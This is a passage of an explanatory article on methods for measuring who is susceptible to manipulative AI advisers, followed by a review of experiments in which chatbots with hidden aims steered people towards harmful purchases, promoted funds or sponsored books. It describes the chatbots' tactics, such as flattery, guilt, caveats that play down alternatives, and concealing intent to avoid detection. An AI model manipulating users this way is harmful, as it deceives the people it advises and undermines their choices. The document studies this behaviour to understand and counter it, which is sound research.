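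Measuring both skills helps but does not fully solve the problem, because every test contains noise. In the made-up example, adjusting for numeracy with a test whose reliability was 0.59 would still leave financial literacy with an apparent effect of about 0.07. The adjustment removes only about half of the false effect. Silverstein and colleagues acknowledge that their own comparisons with other cognitive tests don't correct for this noise.

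### Asking people how good they are with numbers

Many people dislike maths tests, so researchers have tried asking them to rate their own ability instead. The best-known questionnaire is the Subjective Numeracy Scale, which Fagerlin and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Numeracy without a Math Test* in 2007. They tried 49 questions on 703 people surveyed at two hospitals and kept eight of the questions. Four are about ability, such as how good the person is at working with fractions, and four are about preferences, such as how often the person finds numerical information useful.

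Scores on the scale correlated with the Lipkus test at 0.63 to 0.68, which suggested that it could be a good substitute. Later correlations were weaker, ranging from 0.34 to 0.44 with five numeracy tests among the 600 Mechanical Turk workers in *The Numeric Understanding Measures*. Part of the drop may come from how Fagerlin and colleagues chose the questions, since questions often perform worse after the study that selected them. Peters and Bjälkebring concluded in 2015 that the scale measures a related but separate competency, which suggests that it cannot replace a test. Other research that Silverstein and colleagues cite links the scale more to people's motivation to use numbers than to their numerical skill.

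People judge their own numeracy far more accurately than their knowledge of AI, for which self-ratings and test scores correlated at only about 0.05. This may be because most adults were graded in maths for years at school but never in AI.

Studies of AI advice often use fewer than eight questions, and some rely on self-ratings. Greubel and colleagues tested investors' financial literacy but asked them to rate their own mathematical ability. In *GPT has become financially literate*, participants took the six-question test and also rated one statement, that their knowledge of finance was good. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) measured financial expertise as the average rating of three statements, including one about recognising a good investment. The three statements had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.90 among 455 people, higher than any of the numeracy tests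 above, but this does not show that the ratings are accurate.

Relying on self-ratings of numeracy can make its relationship with resistance to manipulative advice much harder to detect. If numeracy correlates with resistance at 0.30 and self-ratings correlate with numeracy at 0.40, self-ratings will correlate with resistance at only about 0.12, assuming that confidence has no effect. A study would need around 540 people to have a good chance of detecting that correlation, compared with about 85 for the original one. But confidence may well have an effect, by making people either quicker to reject advice or less inclined to check it. A self-rating would then combine the effects of skill and confidence, which could cancel out.

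General self-efficacy, a broad confidence that one can cope with whatever comes up, had essentially no correlation with any numeracy test in the Berlin sample.

### Cheating, anxiety and translation

Online participants take these tests unsupervised. Silverstein and colleagues first recruited 614 people and excluded 14 who admitted to looking up answers or using a calculator. Others presumably did the same without admitting it. To make cheating harder, the researchers had written questions whose answers nobody could find online.

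That precaution does little against a chatbot, which can work out unpublished answers. To check their chatbot, Greubel and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini the fund problem 1,000 times, with randomly drawn investment amounts and a neutral request to pick the better fund. It picked correctly 99% of the time, while only 64% of investors without advice did. It would also have little difficulty answering the Big Three questions.

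Cheating with a chatbot could also make financial literacy seem less protective than it is. People who ask a chatbot for quiz answers are probably more likely than others to take its advice about funds, so they would look both financially literate and easily led. Paying for correct answers could make this worse. Choi and colleagues entered participants in a draw for 20,000 won and raised their chance of winning with each correct answer. A prize encourages people to think, but it also gives them a reason to consult a chatbot. Researchers can avoid most of this cheating by testing people in person, as Cokely and colleagues did in Berlin, where participants had pen and paper but no calculators.

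Anxiety can instead lower scores. In *Subjective numeracy scale as a tool for assessing statistical numeracy*, Rolison, Wood and colleagues describe numeracy tests as making patients anxious, especially older ones. If anxiety lowers older people's scores, a study will understate what they know. The effect looks small in the samples researchers usually recruit. Test anxiety correlated with numeracy scores at between −0.09 and −0.16 in Berlin, and Silverstein and colleagues found that Mechanical Turk workers rated being tested as roughly neutral. But people who hate maths tests may not sign up for such studies, or may drop out, so these figures probably understate the problem among the general public.

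Comparisons between countries are even riskier. Cokely and colleagues collected Berlin test scores from university students in 15 countries. In China, 75% of students reached the top group, compared with 4% in Spain. The Chinese students took the test in English at Tsinghua, one of the country's most selective universities, and the Spanish students took it in Spanish at Granada. The gap could reflect admissions, schooling or the translation, and it is impossible to tell from the scores alone how much each contributed. A better way to check a translation is to compare people in both countries who do equally well on the rest of the test and see whether one question is much harder in one language.

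Translating financial questions is not enough, because they rely on assumptions about how people save. Someone who has never come across a share fund may get the diversification question wrong even if they know not to put all their money into one business.

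## How can a study show that a trait changes susceptibility?

Suppose a researcher gives participants a numeracy test, then has them use a biased chatbot, and finds that those who chose the bad option it recommended had lower test scores. Less numerate people might have chosen that option anyway, so the researcher still needs evidence that the chatbot influenced them more than it influenced the other participants.

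### Measuring how far people move

Researchers often measure susceptibility by counting how many people switch to the option an adviser promotes, but people who already preferred that option cannot switch to it. If less numerate people are more likely to prefer it from the start, fewer of them can switch, and they may look harder to manipulate than they are.

Researchers can instead count how many people end up with a dominated option, such as the worse of two funds. They don't need to record a choice before the advice, and personal taste can't explain the result. But people also make this mistake without bad advice, so the count means little unless researchers know how often that happens.

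A belief scale detects smaller changes. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 US adults talked to an AI agent with a harmful hidden aim. They rated how true a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Ratings moved 15.3 points towards the agent's aim among participants who used an ordinary chat window, and 3.3 points among those whose window flagged the agent's manipulative tactics. Both groups talked to the manipulative agent, so the 12-point difference measures the effect of the flags. It is less clear how much of the 15.3 points came from manipulation, because participants could only discuss topics they had given some of their lowest ratings, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again.

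For numerical estimates, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Say a saver expects an investment to be worth £20,000 in ten years. A chatbot promoting it predicts £30,000, and the saver's final estimate is £24,000. The weight of advice is (24,000 − 20,000) / (30,000 − 20,000) = 0.4, so the saver moved 40% of the way to the chatbot's prediction. A weight of 0 means someone ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

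Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it was low quality, and 48% when the description suggested it was good. Moving towards advice is often sensible, since the average of two honest, independent estimates is usually more accurate than either alone. Moving far towards advice therefore shows reliance, and only a comparison with a neutral adviser could show susceptibility to manipulation.

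The formula divides by zero when the advice equals the initial estimate, and it can give extreme weights when the two are close. A saver who first estimates £20,000, is advised £20,100 and settles on £20,500 gets a weight of 5. For one of its summaries, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) therefore excludes cases where the advice was less than five units from the initial estimate, and sets weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1.

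Capping weights at 1 is common and probably harmless. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* reports that about 6% of answers overshoot the advice. Raising negative weights to 0 is riskier in research on manipulation, because it hides people who become suspicious and move away from the advice. It also inflates the average, because random movements away from the advice no longer offset random movements towards it.

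Different behaviour can also produce the same average weight. A mean of 0.3 could come from everyone moving 30% of the way towards the advice, or from 30% of people adopting it fully while the rest ignored it. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed over 100,000 observations from 49 studies. They found that compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies people ignored the advice more often than they compromised. A trait could change how often people reject advice without changing how far the others move.

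### Being bad at the task and being easy to mislead

In a hypothetical experiment, numerate and less numerate people choose between two funds. Researchers randomly give half of each group bad advice and the other half no advice.

| Share choosing the better fund | No advice | Bad advice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerate people | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Less numerate people | 60% | 35% | 25 points |

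Researchers usually analyse such results with a regression, an equation that splits the outcome into separate contributions:

Y = b0 + b1(bad advice) + b2(trait) + b3(bad advice × trait)

Here Y is the percentage choosing the better fund. "Bad advice" is 1 for people who received it and 0 for others, and "trait" is 1 for numerate people and 0 for less numerate people. The four coefficients follow from the table:

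- b0 = 60. This is the percentage of less numerate people who choose well without advice.
- b1 = −25. Bad advice lowers that percentage by 25 points.
- b2 = 30. Without advice, numerate people do 30 points better.
- b3 = 5. Bad advice costs numerate people 5 points less than it costs less numerate people.

Only b3 concerns susceptibility. It is an interaction, meaning that the effect of the advice depends on numeracy. A trait that changes an effect in this way is called a moderator. The coefficient b2 reflects skill at choosing funds, independent of chatbots.

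If everyone in this experiment had received bad advice, researchers would see only the 70% and the 35%. The 35-point gap between them is the sum of b2 and b3, and researchers could not separate the two using these data. The same two figures would appear if the advice had no effect and numerate people were 35 points better at choosing funds. Researchers therefore need a comparison group that got no advice or talked to a neutral adviser.

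Recording each person's first choice only partly substitutes for a control group, since people sometimes change their minds just because they are asked again. If less numerate people do this more often, they will look easier to manipulate when their choices are only less stable.

A main effect is the effect of one thing averaged over everybody. In the example, the main effect of bad advice is a loss of 22.5 points, midway between 20 and 25. When the trait is coded as 0 or 1, b1 describes only the people coded 0, though it is easily mistaken for the main effect. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* tests whether people accept more advice from an AI that sometimes withholds it. It correctly notes in its tables that the treatment coefficient applies only to people who did not rate their own financial expertise highly.

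Even a clear interaction would not prove that numeracy itself protects people. Researchers can assign advisers at random but not numeracy, and numerate people may also be better educated or read more slowly. To adjust for education, the regression would have to include the interaction between education and bad advice as well as education itself, because the education term alone only adjusts for educated people choosing better funds in general. Teaching numeracy to a random half of participants would be a more direct test.

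### Points and odds can disagree

In the invented example, less numerate people lose more in percentage points, but numerate people lose more in odds, the number of people who choose well for each person who chooses badly. The odds fall from 90/10 = 9 to 70/30 = 2.3 among numerate people, a factor of 3.9, and from 60/40 = 1.5 to 35/65 = 0.54 among less numerate people, a factor of 2.8.

Both calculations are correct. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, uses the logarithm of the odds. On that scale b3 would be about −0.33, so a researcher who looked only at its sign might report that numeracy makes people more susceptible.

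*Precise Answers to Vague Questions* (Rohrer and Arslan, 2021) shows the same reversal with simulated data on a mentoring programme meant to stop employees quitting. Mentoring cut quitting from 46.0% to 32.1% among people who worked on site and from 4.5% to 1.1% among people who worked remotely. The drop was larger for on-site workers in percentage points (13.9 compared with 3.4), but larger for remote workers in log-odds.

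Rohrer and Arslan argue that the right scale depends on the decision. A regulator who wants to know where bad advice costs the most people money should use percentage points. In the invented example, bad advice does more damage among the less numerate, leading to 25 extra bad choices per 100 people. A psychologist might prefer log-odds, on the assumption that advice shifts each person's underlying tendency to choose well, though the data cannot confirm this. Reporting all four percentages is safest, because readers can then calculate either measure.

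The disagreement between log-odds and percentage points disappears when a treatment moves two groups in opposite directions, because changing the scale can't turn a rise into a fall. In the experiment on withheld advice, people with high self-rated expertise accepted advice more often if the AI had sometimes stayed silent (53.3% against 38.2%). Other people accepted it slightly less often (68.1% against 73.4%), although that drop could be due to chance. The researchers found an interaction on both scales, and it was about 19 percentage points after adjustments.

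Floor and ceiling effects can also produce a misleading interaction. Suppose the fund problem is so hard that only 10% of less numerate people solve it without advice. Bad advice can then lower their success rate by at most 10 points, while numerate people who start at 60% could drop by 30. The less numerate would appear resistant because their success rate had little room to fall. Belief scales have the same problem at the top, where someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can move only 5 points closer to the adviser's view.

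The problem is worst when the trait strongly affects the outcome even without advice, because this pushes one group towards the end of the scale. This is likely when the trait is numeracy and the task involves arithmetic. For rating scales, Rohrer and Arslan recommend statistical models that treat a top score as "at least this high". For choices, it is probably better to pilot the task and adjust its difficulty until both groups start well away from 0% and 100%.

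### When to measure the trait

Researchers can measure a trait before or after the advice, and either order can distort the result. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2023) analyses this trade-off.

Measuring a trait before people receive the advice can change how they respond to it, an effect researchers call priming. If people are asked whether they notice when AI is influencing them, they can almost certainly guess the purpose of the experiment. A difficult numeracy test could make people more likely to check figures, or make them feel so incompetent that they defer to the chatbot.

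Measuring a trait after the conversation, as the fund experiment and the Google DeepMind study did, avoids priming participants but lets the conversation affect their answers. Suppose 200 people talk to a manipulative chatbot, and half of them start with high confidence in their AI skills. Confidence has no effect on resistance, and half of each group resists. But resisting raises some people's confidence, so 25 of the 50 low-confidence resisters now rate their skills highly. Researchers who measure confidence at this point will find that 75 of 125 confident people resisted (60%), compared with 25 of the other 75 (33%). Confidence will seem to protect people, even though the whole gap comes from resisters who became confident afterwards.

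Tests are less exposed to this than self-ratings, but a long chat could still tire or discourage people enough to lower their scores.

To reduce priming, researchers can measure the trait in an earlier session, wait days or weeks, and then invite the same people to what looks like an unrelated study. Blackwell and colleagues describe work by Sheagley and Clifford, who compared asking the questions just before several political science experiments with asking them in an earlier survey. The results were similar, which suggests that priming is often a minor problem. But experiments on manipulation depend more than most on participants not being suspicious, and some priming effects have lasted for weeks. Adding an earlier session also costs more, and some people don't return for the second.

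Another option is to measure the trait before the advice in a random half of participants and afterwards in the other half. Blackwell and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in Kenya that used this design. It tested whether campaign speeches about land won more support from people who felt insecure about their land rights. In both orders, the estimated effect was 25 to 50 percentage points larger among insecure people, but the difference was statistically significant only in the combined data. Agreement between the two orders is reassuring, though Blackwell and colleagues show that it cannot rule out bias without further assumptions.

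Measuring the trait first also lets researchers sort people into high and low scorers and randomly assign advisers within each group, so that neither adviser gets most of the high scorers by chance. In the experiment on withheld advice, the researchers did this using one question about financial expertise. The average self-rating on their full scale was 3.18 in one condition and 3.17 in the other.

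### Why interactions need so many people

Showing whom manipulation works on usually takes a far larger study than showing that it works. The statistician Andrew Gelman gives a rule of thumb in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). It assumes two equally common types of people, half of whom get the treatment, and an interaction half the size of the main effect.

Part of the reason is that interaction estimates are noisier than main-effect estimates. To estimate a main effect, researchers compare the averages of two halves of the sample. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in that estimate, is 2σ/√N, where N is the number of people and σ measures how much outcomes vary between people. To estimate an interaction, researchers combine the averages of four quarters of the sample. Each average comes from fewer people and all four add error,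 so the standard error is 4σ/√N, twice as large.

If the interaction is also half as big as the main effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter of the main effect's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting the interaction as reliably as the main effect takes 4² = 16 times as many people. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting this interaction. When it does detect the interaction, chance has usually inflated the estimate, which is on average more than three times the true value.

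How many more people a study needs depends on how much the treatment's effect differs between the groups. In his 2023 follow-up, Gelman points out that if a treatment has an effect of 30 in one group and 10 in the other, researchers need only four times as many people to detect the difference as to detect the main effect. If it has an effect of 40 in one group and none in the other, they need no more people than for the main effect.

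An interaction is much harder to detect in the invented fund experiment, where the main effect is 22.5 points and the interaction is 5 points. About 120 people would give an 80% chance of detecting the main effect, but the same chance of detecting the interaction would take about 9,600. A study of 500 people, which is large for this field, could reliably detect the interaction only if it were at least about 22 points. Bad advice would then have to have an effect of about 33 points in one group and about 11 in the other.

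Researchers sometimes get round this by testing each group separately. If bad advice has a statistically significant effect on less numerate people but not on numerate people, they conclude that numeracy protects people. The blog Data Colada lists this practice among the reasons why so many underpowered studies seem to succeed. To support that conclusion, researchers have to test the difference between the two effects. Suppose the less numerate group loses 25 points and the numerate group loses 15, each with a standard error of 10. The first loss is significant and the second is not, but the difference between them is 10 points with a standard error of 14, which could easily be due to chance.

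Such findings have mostly failed to replicate in other fields. Von Hippel and Schuetze (2025) report in *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* that about one in five interactions held up in four large replication projects, compared with half of main effects. A single small study that finds a protective trait therefore deserves considerable doubt. A small study that finds no such trait is even less informative, because it would probably have missed the trait if it existed.

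Unreliable tests shrink observed correlations, an effect called attenuation. If a test has a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.30 appears as 0.30 × √0.5 = 0.21, and detecting it takes roughly twice as many people.

Measurement error also attenuates interactions. Suppose a short numeracy test misclassifies 20% of the numerate people and 20% of the less numerate people in the fund experiment. Those classified as numerate would lose 21 points on average, and those classified as less numerate would lose 24. The interaction would shrink from 5 points to 3, and the study would need about 29,000 people instead of about 9,600. Using a longer test to reduce misclassification would cost less than recruiting 19,000 more people.

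### Dropping participants and testing many traits

Online studies attract bots and people who click through without reading, so researchers exclude participants who fail basic checks. In the experiment on withheld advice, 145 of the 600 people recruited failed a bot check, an attention check or a test of whether they understood the instructions, which left 455 for analysis.

Excluding people who fail comprehension checks is a particular problem in studies of numeracy, because those people may be the least numerate and the easiest to mislead. Suppose 40% of the less numerate people in the fund experiment fail such a check and lose 40 points because of bad advice, while the other 60% lose only 15. The group's average loss is still 25 points. If all the numerate people pass, excluding those who fail would leave an average loss of 15 points among the less numerate and 20 among the numerate. The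 result would reverse, making less numerate people look more resistant.

In the study of withheld advice, the researchers specified their exclusions in advance and found that the remaining groups were similar in expertise, confidence and accuracy. This supports their comparison of the two advisers, but it doesn't show that the people they excluded would have responded like those they kept. The comprehension check came after random assignment and tested each group on its own instructions. The final groups had 213 and 242 people, so if they started out equal, the researchers lost 29% of one and 19% of the other. Giving everyone the same check before assignment would avoid this imbalance, and reporting the numeracy of the excluded people would show whether it differed from that of the people who remained.

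The more traits a study tests, the more likely it is to produce a false positive. An experiment has one main effect of bad advice, but researchers can test whether that effect varies with the answers to each survey question (an interaction). If they test ten unrelated traits, none of which affects susceptibility, and use the usual 5% threshold, they have a 40% chance of at least one "significant" result (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40). Trying different cut-offs between high and low scorers can raise that chance further.

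Preregistration limits this freedom. Before collecting data, researchers publicly record which traits they will test, how they will score them and whom they will exclude. They can still explore other traits, as long as they label those results as exploratory and try to confirm them with new participants. When they plan to test several traits, they can require stronger evidence for each. The simplest correction divides the usual 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so ten traits would each need a p-value below 0.005. This makes false positives rarer, but the study then needs more participants to detect a trait that does matter.

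## How strongly do manipulative AI advisers move people?

In three experiments from 2025 and 2026, AI advisers with hidden aims raised the share of harmful or promoted choices by about 30 percentage points in several settings, but by less than 10 in another. The effect's size depends heavily on what the comparison group saw.

### What people had to decide

Sabour and colleagues asked 116 people to choose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop, each from four unbranded options. One option met the needs and budget described in the scenario. The others were a suspiciously cheap product with few or no reviews, an over-budget product with more features than needed, and a product with a low initial price but subscription fees that would eventually exceed the budget. Another 117 people were given three emotional dilemmas. The best option was to take practical steps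 and seek support, and the harmful ones were avoiding the problem, venting and self-blame.

Three versions of GPT-4o gave the advice. The first had neutral instructions to serve the user's interests, the second had a hidden aim, and the third had the same hidden aim plus a list of eleven psychological tactics, including flattery, guilt and false urgency. All three had access to the participant's personality scores.

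Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on a much larger scale, with 10,101 people. They ran nine studies, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. In the policy studies, participants considered a proposal such as letting police use live facial recognition. In finance, they split a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a riskier one. In health, they compared two invented supplements, one more effective and the other less risky. Within each subject, researchers randomly assigned about a third of participants to each of these conditions:

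- Explicit steering: the chatbot had a hidden goal, such as promoting the riskier fund, and instructions to use particular manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear.
- Non-explicit steering: the chatbot had a hidden goal but no instructions to use those cues. Its instructions also told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- Information cards: participants did not talk to a chatbot. They turned over cards with short arguments, which also favoured one option.

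Afterwards, participants could sign a petition about the policy, or ask to consult a professional about their investments or supplement. They could also commit money by donating part of their bonus to a campaign group, staking an extra bonus of about a dollar on their chosen split of funds, or giving up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. Participants learned only at the end that the campaign groups, funds and supplements did not exist.

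Neither option in these studies was plainly bad, so someone who moved towards the riskier fund had followed the chatbot's advice but had not necessarily made a mistake.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 US e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored. Some participants used a search engine that put sponsored books at the top. Others talked to a chatbot, running on one of five leading models, that either described all books neutrally or had instructions to promote the sponsored ones. Because the sponsored books were picked at random, they should have suited readers about as well as the others, so choosing one probably did little harm.

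### How large the effects were

The table compares each manipulative adviser with the comparison group that best isolates its effect. The figures from Akbulut and colleagues cover explicit steering and include only people who initially leaned against the promoted option.

| Outcome | Comparison group | Comparison group's rate | Rate with manipulative adviser | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful change of mind about a purchase, Sabour and colleagues | Neutral chatbot | 28.3% | 61.4% | 33 points |
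| Harmful change of mind about a dilemma, Sabour and colleagues | Neutral chatbot | 12.8% | 42.3% | 30 points |
| Switch to the promoted fund, Akbulut and colleagues | Slanted cards | 35.2% | 65.1% | 30 points |
| Switch to the promoted side of a policy debate, Akbulut and colleagues | Slanted cards | 31.5% | 49.1% | 18 points |
| Switch to the promoted supplement, Akbulut and colleagues | Slanted cards | 46.3% | 55.1% | 9 points |
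| Choice of a sponsored book, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* | Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 61.2% | 34 points |

The abstract of the paper by Sabour and colleagues gives different figures for purchases than the table does, 35.8% with the neutral chatbot and 62.3% with the manipulative one. The table's figures are more likely to be right because they appear in both the paper's results and its detailed tables and, unlike the abstract's, add up to 100% with the other outcomes.

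A "harmful change" in that study means switching from the best option to a harmful one or from one harmful option to another, so some of these people were no worse off. But after the conversation, people rated the best option highest, alone or tied, in only 15% of purchases with the manipulative chatbot, compared with 48% with the neutral one.

Part of this difference arose because the neutral chatbot gave good advice. On a ten-point scale, people who talked to it raised their average rating of the best product from 6.2 to 7.2, while people who talked to the manipulative chatbot lowered theirs from 6.4 to 5.8. Manipulation therefore accounts for less than half of the final gap in these ratings, and most of the rest comes from the neutral chatbot's help. Ratings of the product that the manipulative chatbot was secretly promoting are better evidence of its influence, because they rose by 1.5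 points with that chatbot and 0.2 with the neutral one.

The information cards also favoured one option, so the studies by Akbulut and colleagues may understate how far a manipulative chatbot would move people who had seen nothing. But reading cards also differs from having a conversation, and some of the 30-point gap in finance could come from talking through the decision, which people could do with an honest chatbot too. An extra group with a neutral chatbot would have helped to separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of conversation.

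The book experiment has the cleanest comparison. Both groups used the same chat window and saw a sponsored book first, so the 34-point gap between them comes from instructing the chatbot to persuade. Replacing the search engine with a neutral chatbot raised the share who chose a sponsored book only from 22.4% to 26.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The AI advisers changed people's beliefs more than what they did with their money. In the finance studies, 62% of people in the explicit-steering group staked their extra bonus, compared with 52% of those who read cards. People staked it on whatever split they had chosen, so the decision to stake partly measures confidence in their own plan, whether or not it matched the chatbot's. Donations to campaign groups rose from 12% to 15% and supplement trials from 10% to 11%, but neither rise was statistically significant.

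### Whether manipulative tactics add anything

In the study by Sabour and colleagues, a chatbot with a hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics produced harmful changes in 59.6% of purchases and 41.5% of dilemmas. These rates were almost exactly the same as those for a chatbot with only the hidden aim.

Each group had only around 40 people, so the study could have missed a real effect of the tactics. For purchases, the data are compatible with the tactics adding about 10 percentage points of harm. Even the chatbot without a list of tactics was instructed to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before replying, and GPT-4o had presumably learned about flattery and guilt from its training data.

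Akbulut and colleagues found a similar pattern in their policy studies. They used another language model to check the chatbot's messages for eight manipulative cues. It detected at least one cue in 30.3% of messages under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet the chatbots were about equally persuasive, with 49% of people switching sides under explicit steering and 46% under non-explicit steering.

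Appeals to fear or guilt may even have backfired. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the chatbot made such appeals, and more likely to do so where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on sources such as the news. These are correlations, and the chatbot may have turned to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for the number of tests.

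Health was an exception. Under explicit steering, 55% of people switched supplements, but only 41% did under non-explicit steering, which was no more effective than the cards. Telling a chatbot to manipulate people can therefore make it more persuasive, at least when it is otherwise unconvincing.

The book experiment shows most clearly how a chatbot persuades people when left to choose its own methods. The chatbot rarely told outright lies about the books. It praised sponsored books in almost every description and wrote an average of 67 more words about them than about the others. It also played down the other books by adding caveats or describing them in a flat sentence or two. Playing down the other books predicted people's choices better than praise did. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot used more caveats against the alternatives, even after the researchers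 adjusted for its other methods.

Praise was so common that the researchers could hardly compare conversations with and without it, so its effect may be larger than this suggests. The chatbot also chose its methods in response to each reader, and readers who were easier to persuade may have prompted different methods. Still, a reader who checked every claim about the sponsored book could miss that the chatbot had undersold the other four books.

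### Why finance looked riskier than health or emotional problems

Sabour et al. and Akbulut et al. both conclude that people were more open to manipulation in financial decisions than in some others, but both comparisons are less clear than they look.

Across all three chatbots, Sabour and colleagues counted harmful changes in 49.4% of purchases and 32.2% of emotional dilemmas. They suggest that people trust AI too much on financial questions because it seems objective. But harmful changes were also more common for purchases with the neutral chatbot, at 28.3% compared with 12.8% for dilemmas. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the manipulative one added 33 percentage points for purchases and 30 for dilemmas, and the 3-point difference could easily be due to chance. The purchases seem to have been harder decisions, or ones on which people held weaker views. People may therefore have been worse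 at the purchase decisions without being easier to mislead about them, a distinction that also matters when comparing types of people.

In the studies by Akbulut and colleagues, much of the contrast between finance and health comes from differences in the cards' effect. The researchers also measured how often people who were neutral or already leaned towards the promoted option moved at least halfway from their starting position to full support. Under explicit steering by the chatbot, 59% did so in health and 49% in finance. With the cards, 58% did so in health but only 17% in finance. The chatbot therefore outperformed the cards by 32 percentage points in finance and 1 point in health, even though it strengthened views more often in health.

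The difference may come from how the researchers presented the cards. The health cards looked like customer reviews, with comments such as "Out cold in 15 minutes!", while the finance cards summarised the views of analysts. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the reviews may have appealed to people more.

Under non-explicit steering, participants also rated the chatbot as less knowledgeable about health than about finance (2.8 versus 4.1 out of 5) and found it more repetitive in health. The researchers suspect that built-in safeguards on medical topics made it stick closely to the information it had received. If so, the weak effect in health is due to this model's safeguards, and a model with fewer of them might influence people more.

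### Differences between India, the UK and the US

The studies by Akbulut and colleagues included 2,762 people in India, 3,590 in the UK and 3,749 in the US. The researchers compared the countries on four outcomes in each subject area: strengthened views, switched views, willingness to take a first step such as signing a petition, and willingness to commit money. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the paper's detailed table, the UK and the US differed in 5 of 12.

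People in India were more likely to take a first step or commit money in the policy and health studies, although fewer of them strengthened their views. A chatbot that changes people's beliefs may not change their behavior, and how much it affects each may vary by country.

These comparisons combine everyone in each country, including those who only read cards, so they don't show that people in India are easier to manipulate. The differences could reflect a general willingness to sign petitions or donate. The paper does not report whether the gap between the chatbot and the cards was larger in India.

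The decisions, funds and bonuses also differed between countries. Participants in India considered farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the rights of gig workers, while those in the UK considered taxes on private schools, high-speed rail and facial recognition. Adapting the tasks made them more realistic, but differences in results between countries may be due to the topics.

### Whether people noticed

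Most people did not notice that anything was wrong. In the study by Sabour and colleagues, 78.9% of shoppers who talked to the chatbot that used tactics still called it helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. The researchers did not ask shoppers whether the chatbot had an ulterior motive, but they looked for that suspicion in shoppers' comments. It came up in 11 of 38 comments about the chatbot that used tactics, 5 of 38 about the one with only a hidden aim, and none about the neutral one. Tactics may have made the manipulation easier to spot without making it more effective, although the difference in suspicion between the two manipulative chatbots could be due to chance. In the emotional dilemmas, fewer than 10% of people suspected an ulterior motive in their comments about either manipulative chatbot.

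In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, only 22.3% of people who had talked to the persuasive chatbot said, when asked, that it was biased towards certain books. That figure probably overstates how many detected the sales talk, since 10.7% said the same of the neutral chatbot. Those who noticed the persuasive chatbot's bias were usually right about which books it favoured, as on average 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

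Two further groups in the book experiment received different treatment:

| Chatbot | Chose a sponsored book | Said the chatbot was biased |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% |
| Persuasive | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| Persuasive, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% |
| Persuasive, with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% |

Disclosure had little effect. The third group read a warning that the chatbot would promote some books and saw a label on each one, but more than half still chose a sponsored book. The drop of 5.7 percentage points was not statistically significant, though the 95% confidence interval ran from a drop of 15 points to a rise of 4, so labels might still help somewhat. The researchers suggest that people noticed the label but did not treat the chatbot's arguments as advertising. Some may also have seen the label and reasonably decided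 they wanted the book anyway. Disclosure could work differently where more money is at stake, such as when a bank reveals its interest in a fund.

Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive but harder to detect. Its instructions were to describe all books at similar length, which limited one of its main methods of persuasion. A company that feared exposure might still choose concealment, because even this version persuaded far more people than the neutral chatbot did.

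The researchers also offered everyone a dollar in place of their book. Among people who had talked to the persuasive chatbot, 37.6% kept the book, compared with 33.1% of search engine users, a difference that was not significant. The researchers take this as a sign that the chatbot created real conviction. Another explanation is that readers were nearly indifferent between several well-reviewed books on a subject they had asked about. That would also make them unusually easy to steer, which is a reason for caution in applying the 34-point effect to mortgages or pensions.

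After people learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasive groups and by 1 point among search engine users. Most of those who had wanted the book still wanted it.

### What the experiments found about personal traits

Of the three papers, only the one by Sabour and colleagues reports how people's traits relate to their choices. The researchers scored each decision as −1 for a harmful change, 0 for no change and +1 for a beneficial change. They estimated how the score varied with the type of chatbot and with people's traits.

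For purchases, people with lower self-esteem made more harmful changes (P = 0.03). A ten-point difference on the self-esteem scale went with a difference of about 0.2 in the score, compared with 0.59 for talking to the manipulative chatbot instead of the neutral one. The weak link with trust in AI mentioned earlier (P = 0.09) was not significant at the usual 0.05 level, nor was a tendency for people the paper describes as unemployed to make more harmful changes (P = 0.08). The paper's tables label these 14 people only as "other", meaning neither in full-time nor part-time work, so they may have included students and retired people.

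The self-esteem result is weak evidence because the researchers tested so many characteristics at once. Apart from the type of chatbot, their analysis had 27 terms for purchases and the same 27 for emotional dilemmas. If none of these 54 terms mattered, about 2.7 would still have P values below 0.05 by chance, and only two did. One was self-esteem for purchases, but self-esteem had no clear relationship with choices in the emotional dilemmas (P = 0.40). The other was a sense of obligation to return favours and follow social norms, which was associated with better choices in the dilemmas (P = 0.008). This is odd because the question came from a scale of vulnerability to online scams.

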